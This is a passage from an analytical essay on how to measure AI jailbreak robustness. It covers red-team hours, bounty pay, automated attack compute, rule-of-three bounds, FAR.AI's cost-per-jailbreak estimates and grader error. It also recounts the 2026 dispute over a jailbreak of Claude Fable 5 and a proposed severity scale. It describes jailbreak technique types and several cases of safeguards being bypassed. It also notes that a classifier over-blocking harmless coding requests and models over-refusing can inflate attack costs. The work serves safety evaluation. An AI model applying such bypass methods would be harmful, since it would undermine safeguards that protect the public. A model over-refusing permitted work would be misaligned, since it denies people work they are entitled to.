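Newer results are similar. In 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that take the model several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the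 institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

The seven-hour figure was for biology and the six-hour figure was for hacking, where criminals are much harder to tell apart from the security staff who ask similar questions. The two figures therefore don't show that safeguards had stopped improving.

### What an hour buys

The institute's testers are specialists, and it expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Skill varies widely even among volunteers. All 339 participants in Anthropic's public challenge got past the first question, but only four got past the eighth. Adding up their hours gives an hour from one of those four the same weight as an hour from someone who passed only the first question.

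Access can make the same expert much faster. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave British and American government testers early versions of the filters, unprotected models to practise on, and internal documents listing known weaknesses. The testers could also see the filters' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close, whereas ordinary users see only a refusal. Anthropic found that this access let the testers discover more sophisticated weaknesses, while bounties bring in many varied reports.

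For a regulator, this means that seven hours of testing with inside information can be stronger evidence than 70 hours without it. The seven hours may also understate how long an outsider would need. Readers can't correct for either effect unless the report describes the testers' access.

Pay affects who takes part and when they stop. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the private test, or about $20 per estimated hour. The public challenge paid about $15 an hour. Those are low averages for specialist work, and most participants must have earned little or nothing. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a higher top reward, $25,000, for a later test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the private test got paid once their answers reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, and that they might have found more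 powerful attacks with enough incentive to continue.

The participants also didn't have to worry about losing their accounts. In the final bounty they made about 114 attempts per recorded hour. A company that monitors its users would probably suspend someone who tried that on the ordinary service long before the thirtieth hour. The attacker would then have to open new accounts and work more slowly. This helps the defender, but a claim that relies on it should state how quickly the company suspends people and how easily they can return. Suspension doesn't protect an open-weight model that attackers run on their own computers.

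The time needed to break a system can fall overnight, because a jailbreak that took seven hours to find takes ten minutes to repeat once somebody posts it. Contestants competing for a prize have good reason to keep their methods secret, so a thousand hours of competition may include the same early mistakes hundreds of times. A team that shares its notes should get further in the same number of hours.

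### When programs do the attacking

Hours of human work mean even less when the attackers use software. Six days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reported on hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against two models. The people in Anthropic's final bounty had needed 1,736 hours to make 198,000 attempts.

Some developers now count computer hours instead. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models, and OpenAI converted its total into hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip.) That is about 80 years on one chip, or a month on a thousand. The effort is large, but it can't be converted into hours of human work, and its value as evidence depends on how good the attacking program was. Kurakin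 and colleagues' weaker attackers, for example, made no progress against Gemini 4 Argon, however many attempts they made.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that automated methods have since beaten deployed classifiers. Hours of human red teaming from before those methods existed therefore don't show whether a classifier resists them, just as a cipher's record from before anyone attacked it with an AI model doesn't show whether it resists that kind of attack.

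Recent claims of robustness rest on several kinds of testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence includes tests by OpenAI and outsiders, new rounds of automated attack, and regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. But a new jailbreak can still succeed within hours against a model that passes every regression test.

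### When the finds came

A total number of hours would be much more informative if the report also gave the time at which testers found each jailbreak. Suppose two companies each commission 1,000 hours of red teaming and repair every weakness as soon as someone reports it. The first company's testers find jailbreaks after 10, 50, 200 and 700 hours, and the second's after 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. If both companies report only "four jailbreaks in 1,000 hours", readers can't tell the two results apart. Yet the first system started out worse, and each repair made the next jailbreak much harder to find. The second company's repairs seem to have made no difference, and its customers should expect another jailbreak after about 250 more hours of red teaming.

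The report should also show how the hours were divided among people. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each in Anthropic's private test and about 11 in the public challenge. Yet the only universal jailbreak found against the first version that read question and answer together took 100 hours to find. Hundreds of people who each give up after a weekend could easily miss an attack that takes one person a month to find, however many hours they work in total.

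When a developer leaves the system unchanged during a test, as Anthropic did in the public challenge, successes can become more frequent as participants learn. All four people who passed every question did so in the last two days, so the success rate was rising when the test ended. Had the challenge lasted only five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody found a universal jailbreak in roughly 2,600 hours, assuming participants worked about the same number of hours each day.

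## How can test results be turned into an estimate of an attacker's cost?

Suppose testers try 1,000 jailbreaks on a chatbot and every one fails. Jailbreaks of that kind might still work occasionally, and a short calculation limits how often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn reaches 2.996. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is therefore about

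3/n.

If 1,000 attempts all fail, the statisticians' rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.3%. At any higher rate, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

An attacker whose attempts succeed with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. If testers make 1,000 attempts and all of them fail, the result supports the claim that attackers need at least 333 on average, a third of the number the testers made. A developer who wants to show that a jailbreak costs at least $1 million on average therefore has to spend about $3 million on failed attempts. If the true average is exactly $1 million, about one attacker in ten will succeed after spending $100,000 or less.

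The rule works well for a factory that tests 1,000 light bulbs from a large batch, because the sample is random and customers will get bulbs from the same batch. But attackers don't choose their jailbreaks at random from the testers' list. The jailbreaks on a list also tend to share tricks, so if one fails, others probably will too.

### What FAR.AI paid for a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies and calculated what each successful jailbreak had cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The group collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are ways of framing a harmful request. The rest change the request's format, follow it with a fixed message, or add something to it, such as a persona for the model.

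The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The team tried them on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

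To save money, the team first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. Those that worked on at least 4 were tried on 24 requests, and those that worked on at least half of the 24 were tried on all 72. A jailbreak with a 75% success rate would pass the first round about 97% of the time, so this screening probably missed few jailbreaks that effective.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-built combinations | Average cost of each by random search |
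|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | reported as above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | reported as above $14,200 |

Each jailbreak in the table is universal in at least one domain, so an attacker who needs only one answer may spend much less. When the team repeated each request ten times with no jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave at least one answer that counted as a success to 15 of the 180 more technical requests.

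### The formula behind the prices

The $58 and $278 figures are the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This method counts sixty variations on one trick as sixty discoveries, although an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what someone would spend to find a first universal jailbreak in a given domain.

Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order, screens each on 8 requests, and drops it if fewer than 4 work. The attacker then confirms the survivors on a total of 103 requests. It takes about that many to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the worse one and a 20% risk of rejecting the better one. The expected cost is

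c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N/W × R,

where c is the price of an attempt, s is the average chance that a combination passes the screen, N is the number of combinations tested, and W is the number expected to pass both stages. If s is 10%, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination instead of 103. R corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 when the successful combinations have no techniques in common, and it rises as they overlap, because a search is less likely to stumble on one weakness than on one of ten.

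With this formula, the first universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs between $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for hacking. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. Both ranges leave out biological weapons, where the random search found nothing. Attackers who skipped the screen would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

The formula's estimate partly reflects the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works, which a careless attacker could skip. Timm and colleagues found that raising the required success rate from 75% to 90% of requests lowers the estimated cost, even though jailbreaks that meet the higher threshold should be rarer. One reason is that, with the same statistical test, it takes only 25 attempts to confirm a jailbreak at 90%.

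The choice of method also changes which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists hacking as Grok's cheapest domain at $24. That figure appears to come from simple division, whereas the formula makes hacking the most expensive of the four domains with any universal jailbreaks. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this if "attack" means a universal jailbreak, because the team found none for Grok 4.5 in biology, and those found by random search tended to be universal in only one domain.

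### Where does $14,200 come from?

When the search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, following the rule of three. They write that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. Any such limit can apply only to the average cost, since a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

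The $14,200 figure is hard to reproduce. If none of 1,000 combinations works, the attacker should expect to try at least 333. When nearly all combinations fail the screen, trying 333 takes about 2,700 attempts, so a total of $14,200 would mean more than $5 per attempt. The random search on Grok cost 63 × $58, or about $3,650, and included at least 40,000 attempts, so each cost no more than about 9 cents. At that price, 2,700 attempts would cost about $240 before any correction for near-duplicates, but the reported limit for Grok in biology is also $14,200.

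The same figure appears for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, although the models' prices differ. It also appears for an attacker who skips the screen. That attacker would make 103 attempts per combination instead of 8 and should pay about 13 times as much. Timm and colleagues don't explain why the figures match.

The models' ranking is clear from the difference between 63 successes and none, but FAR.AI's headline that costs varied "over a hundredfold" depends on this number. Even if $14,200 is right, FAR.AI is comparing it with figures from simple division. Using the formula for both numbers, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is at least 139-fold for chemical weapons but at least 69-fold for hacking.

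### The expert's 500 combinations

A limit derived from random search applies to an attacker who combines techniques at random. The expert had the same techniques, but 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 6.3% of random combinations. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%.

Suppose the team had tried only 100 random combinations on Gemini. With a success rate of 1.8%, they would have found no jailbreaks about 16% of the time, and in that case the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 3% on the success rate. That limit would have been correct for random search. But a customer who applied it to all attackers would have expected them to need at least 33 tries per jailbreak, while the expert needed about two.

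Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood all 500 of the expert's combinations, which is better evidence. By the rule of three, at most 0.6% of such combinations would work on either model, so this expert would need at least 167 tries on average. But one person designed all 500, spread them evenly over the 23 ways of framing a request, and didn't tailor them to any model. A different expert who studied one model for a month might do much better.

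The 500 combinations also weren't independent. If the framing alone decided whether a jailbreak worked, they would have amounted to only 23 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 12%. The real number of independent trials is probably between 23 and 500, but nobody knows where in that range.

Timm and colleagues found that random search tended to do best in the same domains as the expert, with a correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and domain. They infer that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively instead of finding new ones. This supports using random search to rank poorly defended models. It doesn't show how an expert would fare against a model on which random search found nothing, because all ten pairs came from Grok and Gemini, where random search did find weaknesses.

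### The attacks that were too expensive to test

Timm and colleagues left out every method that repeatedly queries a model and adjusts the attack to its responses, citing cost. The leaderboard is therefore a static evaluation, although a large and varied one. They say the omitted methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

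Tests of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, show how large the difference might be. The team's 1,500 combinations produced no universal jailbreak in any domain, including hacking, but the AI Security Institute's experts had already developed one for hacking in six hours. Even at $500 an hour, that work would cost $3,000. The two groups may have attacked different versions, since OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's test.

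The prices also leave out most of what an attacker would need besides queries. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they include nothing for the time to learn the techniques or replace suspended accounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price. Breaking Grok would probably cost an amateur well over $58.

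But attackers can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for their purpose. FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write sample answers to the harmful requests for use in grading. The team didn't check the answers for accuracy, so it isn't clear how useful that model would be to a criminal. If it is good enough, the price of breaking Claude hardly matters to them.

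### A grader that missed a quarter of the successes

An automated grader built on GPT-5.4 Mini labeled which answers counted as successes. Timm and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 600 answers and found that it wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes.

This makes the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. A jailbreak that truly works on a share α of requests gets an average score of

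0.764 × α + 0.023 × (1 − α).

For the score to reach 75%, α has to be 98%. A jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would average 69% and usually wouldn't count. These figures assume the grader misses successes at the same rate for every jailbreak. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because 77% of the expert's combinations still passed on Grok. The grader more likely missed borderline answers, which weaker jailbreaks would produce more often.

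The grader missed a third of the successes in biology, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average. This could partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any model. Safeguards must have contributed too. When biology requests were sent without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of them before Gemini could answer, and Grok's service blocked more than 80%. The grader could also recognise universal jailbreaks in biology, since ten of the expert's combinations had passed on the older Grok 4.3.

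Nobody knows how often the grader misses a success against well-defended models. The human-labelled sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The labellers first marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as successes, and the grader had missed all five. A blind second review reversed those five labels, so the 200 answers contained no successes to test the grader on.

### Newer models, measured differently

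The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, covers models released since FAR.AI's tests. It gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November 2026. For biological weapons, it was 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%, respectively.

At a success rate of 1.4%, an attacker needs about 71 attempts on average to succeed once, and at 5.7% about 18. Gray Swan's results can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices for universal jailbreaks, because Gray Swan counts individual successes. Gray Swan's results also don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol.

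An average success rate also hides large differences between attackers. In a public contest that Gray Swan held from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or about once every 36 messages. Only 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each. A success therefore cost a skilled participant less than the average rate suggests, while most participants would have paid for attempts that all failed.

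A developer can also make jailbreaks expensive by having its model refuse far too many requests, and FAR.AI didn't test whether the models still answered harmless questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on December 1 that scores models on both resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. The index combines four public tests with a test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques.

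### Counting the attacker's computation

*Risk Under Pressure* measures an attack in arithmetic operations rather than dollars, because a dollar figure changes whenever a company changes its prices. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2 × N × L operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. The method adds up the operations used by the target, by any model that helps write the attack, and by the judge.

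The result is a risk-compute curve. For each number of steps the attacker may take, it shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average computation used so far. One summary of the curve is the computation at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

These curves can show differences that a final success rate hides. One of the attacks tested puts the request into a stock template. After ten steps, it had succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest of three Qwen 2.5 models and 94% of requests to the largest. But succeeding on half the requests took 2.8 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. For a gradient-based attack, it took 20 times as much. An attacker who could use both methods would use the template, so 2.8 is the more relevant figure for a robustness claim.

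When only one kind of attack is tested, the choice of attack can even determine whether a defense appears to help or hurt. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a small model that was given extra safety training. The training cut a prompt-rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75%, but raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67%.

*Risk Under Pressure* records an attack's cost as infinite if the attack never succeeds on at least half of the requests. One Tulu 3 model was assigned an infinite cost against the rewriting attack even though the attack had succeeded on 42% of requests. The experiments stopped after ten queries, and a few more might have raised the success rate to half. A finite lower limit on the cost would describe such a result better.

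Measuring cost this way assumes that the attacker is short of computation. That was hardly true in these experiments. Running the gradient attack on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on a single chip, which is at most 10 cents per request if the chip rents for $2 an hour. The method also doesn't count the skill needed to set up an attack, although skill earns points in Common Criteria's table. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody adapted the attacks to a particular defence, so the experiments are more useful as a demonstration of how to measure cost than as evidence of what it would cost to attack a leading system.

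### Learning from near misses

The rule of three treats all failures alike, but some attempts come closer to succeeding than others. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a jailbreak that failed once might succeed on one try in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a prompt's chance of success on each try its elicitation probability. Testers can use it to gauge an attack's progress, much as cryptographers use the number of broken rounds to gauge progress against AES.

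Jones and colleagues use the ten highest success probabilities among prompts in a small test to predict how well the best prompt in a much larger set would work. They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under their assumption about the distribution's tail, the logarithm of the best prompt's success probability shrinks toward zero by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

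For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶) and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 will work about once in 460 tries, the best of 100,000 once in 60, and the best of a million once in 15. A developer who had seen only failed attacks could use this trend to predict roughly how many prompts an attacker would have to try to find a fairly reliable jailbreak.

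The team tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the best of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, this fell to 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

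Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little computing power. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the best prompt would work on more than half of its tries.

The forecasts can fail if ten prompts are too few to show how the highest probabilities behave. They also require later prompts to come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. Such a forecast might correctly predict how many more of FAR.AI's random combinations someone would have to try to find a better jailbreak of Gemini, but it wouldn't predict that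 an expert could skip most of the search and succeed with nearly half the combinations they tried.

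## What happened when a government had to judge a robustness claim?

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government issued an order that led the company to take the model offline worldwide. Officials had heard of a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic accepted that someone had got past a safeguard but said this gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Governments and developers had no agreed standard for deciding how much such a finding should matter.

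### What Anthropic claimed on June 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, and both are the same underlying model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it to a small group of trusted organisations. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a test of writing working attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

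Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that an external bug bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". The company also wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is "likely impossible", and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

The system card gives details that weaken the first of these statements. In the public bounty, people attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic put at roughly 1,000 hours of work, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. A private bounty on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. If a submission is comparable to an attempt, that result is almost no evidence that Fable 5 was harder to break than Opus 4.8. At the public bounty's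 rate, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 jailbreaks on average, so there was about a 96% chance of finding none. Anthropic also acknowledged that participants couldn't automate their attacks through its programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block.

Other tests were more informative. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its jailbreak sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish a long task. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got the stand-in to exploit a Firefox flaw and needed five days to adapt its method to the final safeguards.

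Anthropic wrote in the system card that it expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is a better claim than the one about 1,000 hours because it specifies both who the attackers are and how much time they have. Whether the institute had already refuted this claim depends on whether answers to single questions count as a break.

### From launch to shutdown and back

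Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". Screenshots showed answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information. Pliny had talked the model out of its refusals, but the classifiers work separately from the model, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had got past them to obtain something dangerous.

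0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, wrote that it already had eleven jailbreaks of Fable 5 when one made headlines. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what each jailbreak obtained.

Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with White House officials during a call about something else.

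The two sides describe the next step differently. According to an earlier article in Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, in a letter that gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company also says it had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

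The order was an export control that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls the order the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

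Talks followed. On June 15, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) listed preventing all jailbreaks of Anthropic's models as one option, but noted that this might be impossible. Two days later, according to a summary in AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, WIRED reported that officials wanted this done before Fable 5 could return. Probably no chatbot people would want to use could meet this condition, for the reasons behind the impossibility results.

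The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

### The case for acting, and the case against

Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. If that was true, only the safeguards kept an exceptionally good hacking tool from hundreds of millions of people. Within days, officials learned that researchers at a company friendly to Anthropic had bypassed the safeguards. Officials couldn't know how far the method extended or who else had found it. They could restore a suspended model in an afternoon, but they couldn't undo any attacks that happened because they waited.

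They may also have had information beyond Amazon's report. According to AInauten's summary, the National Security Agency had found ways around Fable's limits on hacking, chemistry and biology. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* attributes the order to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If either account is right, Anthropic's reply to the Amazon report, however good, didn't address the government's main worry. The public couldn't tell whether either was right. The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that officials had released little about what Amazon had found.

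The suspicion about China would explain why the order applied only to foreigners, even though a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a jailbreak to get past its cybersecurity safeguards because Anthropic had already lifted them.

Many security specialists thought the government had made a serious mistake. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, Stamos said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". The signers feared that developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on, while hackers backed by China kept theirs. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company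 would halt nearly all releases of new leading models.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) takes neither side on how serious the finding was. It argues that everyone should expect jailbreaks, that the response should depend on the risk from each one, and that the government had no process for assessing that risk. This seems to be true of what happened in June. A single narrow jailbreak shouldn't have surprised officials who had read the system card, which already reported several. But the card also described the British institute's progress, so they had reason to fear that something worse would follow.

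### Minor, narrow and universal

Anthropic leaves a safety margin of probably harmless requests around the ones it most wants to stop, and it deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests in that margin too. *Redeploying Fable 5* uses the margin to sort jailbreaks by severity.

A minor jailbreak lets the user get a request past the classifiers, but the request lies inside the margin and is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak lets the user obtain a specific behaviour that is actually dangerous, and a universal jailbreak lets them obtain a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was minor.

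The Amazon finding was therefore a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, and officials were right to call it one, because the researchers got the model to do something its safeguards should have prevented. But the finding didn't refute Anthropic's claim at launch, which was about universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had never claimed that nobody would find a narrow one. Much of the argument in June was between people discussing different claims.

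Anthropic contributed to the confusion by using its terms inconsistently. When it answered Pliny, it said that a true jailbreak had to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition excludes minor jailbreaks, but by the end of the month the company counted them as one of its three kinds of jailbreak.

The meaning of "universal" also changed. In a footnote to the launch post, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets people use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". By June 30, a jailbreak counted as universal if it unblocked an entire class of harmful behaviour. A method that worked on four hacking tasks out of five might well meet the second definition but not the first.

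The launch post said that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks", meaning long jobs that the model carries out with software tools. Three days later, Anthropic also left out that qualification, writing that no testers had found a universal jailbreak. The omission was important because the British institute's method worked on single questions in more than one area of hacking, although the institute hadn't called it universal.

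### Could a weaker model have done the same?

Anthropic's main argument that the Amazon finding was minor was based on giving the report's tasks to other models. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested on that task could do it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

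Others who knew about the findings largely agreed with Anthropic. Stamos, who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Other people familiar with the matter told Axios that Amazon was concerned about "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams write them to understand and fix flaws, but an attacker can use one as a starting point.

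The comparison is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the method that produced them. If Amazon's researchers tried their prompts only on programs with simple flaws, weaker models would match the results even if the same prompts would also work on programs with harder flaws.

Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its account of the experiment covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. A more severe test would use the technique on tasks where the underlying model is far better than its rivals, such as the Firefox test. If Fable 5 with Amazon's prompts wrote working attacks in nearly 88% of trials, the jailbreak would be very serious. If it did so in about 9%, like Opus 4.8, Anthropic would be right.

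The exploit code is also harder to call minor than the rest of the demonstration. Anthropic's June 12 statement described the demonstration as identifying a few known, simple flaws and didn't mention code. Its later post on safeguards lists "exploit development" among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers should block. The code counts as minor mainly because other models can write it, not because of the kind of task it was.

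### A repair for one technique

The 99% figure comes from testing a known technique against a classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop it. The figure doesn't show how well the classifier would work against someone who studied it and changed the prompts. Even with a failure rate below 1%, someone who keeps retrying the old prompts can eventually get some through. Anthropic adds that what does get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

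The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that when Fable 5 was asked for recent research on jailbreaks for the article, the safeguards passed the request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, the Amazon jailbreak alone was a poor reason to withdraw the model. But this is Anthropic's description of CAISI's view. Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, a claim that isn't in Anthropic's post.

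In July, FAR.AI's fixed list of attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 either.

### Scoring a jailbreak

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four days before the controls ended, CNAS had proposed four criteria, which overlap with Anthropic's.

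| Axis of the CJS scale | What raises the score | Closest criterion from CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have | Unlocks |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who has the technique needs little effort or skill to use it | Diffusion, in part |
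| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Diffusion |
| None | | Depth: does it work for one answer, a conversation or a long task? |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes to get a minimum level. Scorers may raise this level, for example if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it.

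The scale scores discoverability separately from ease of weaponization. This avoids a weakness in the Common Criteria table, which combines the time needed to find an attack with the time needed to carry it out. A jailbreak that took experts months to find but works on the first try scores low on discoverability and high on ease of weaponization. Its discoverability score rises to the maximum once somebody posts it.

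CNAS's extra criterion, depth, would have been useful in June. The British institute could soon get single answers from Fable 5 but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long attack, and the CJS scale doesn't record that difference separately.

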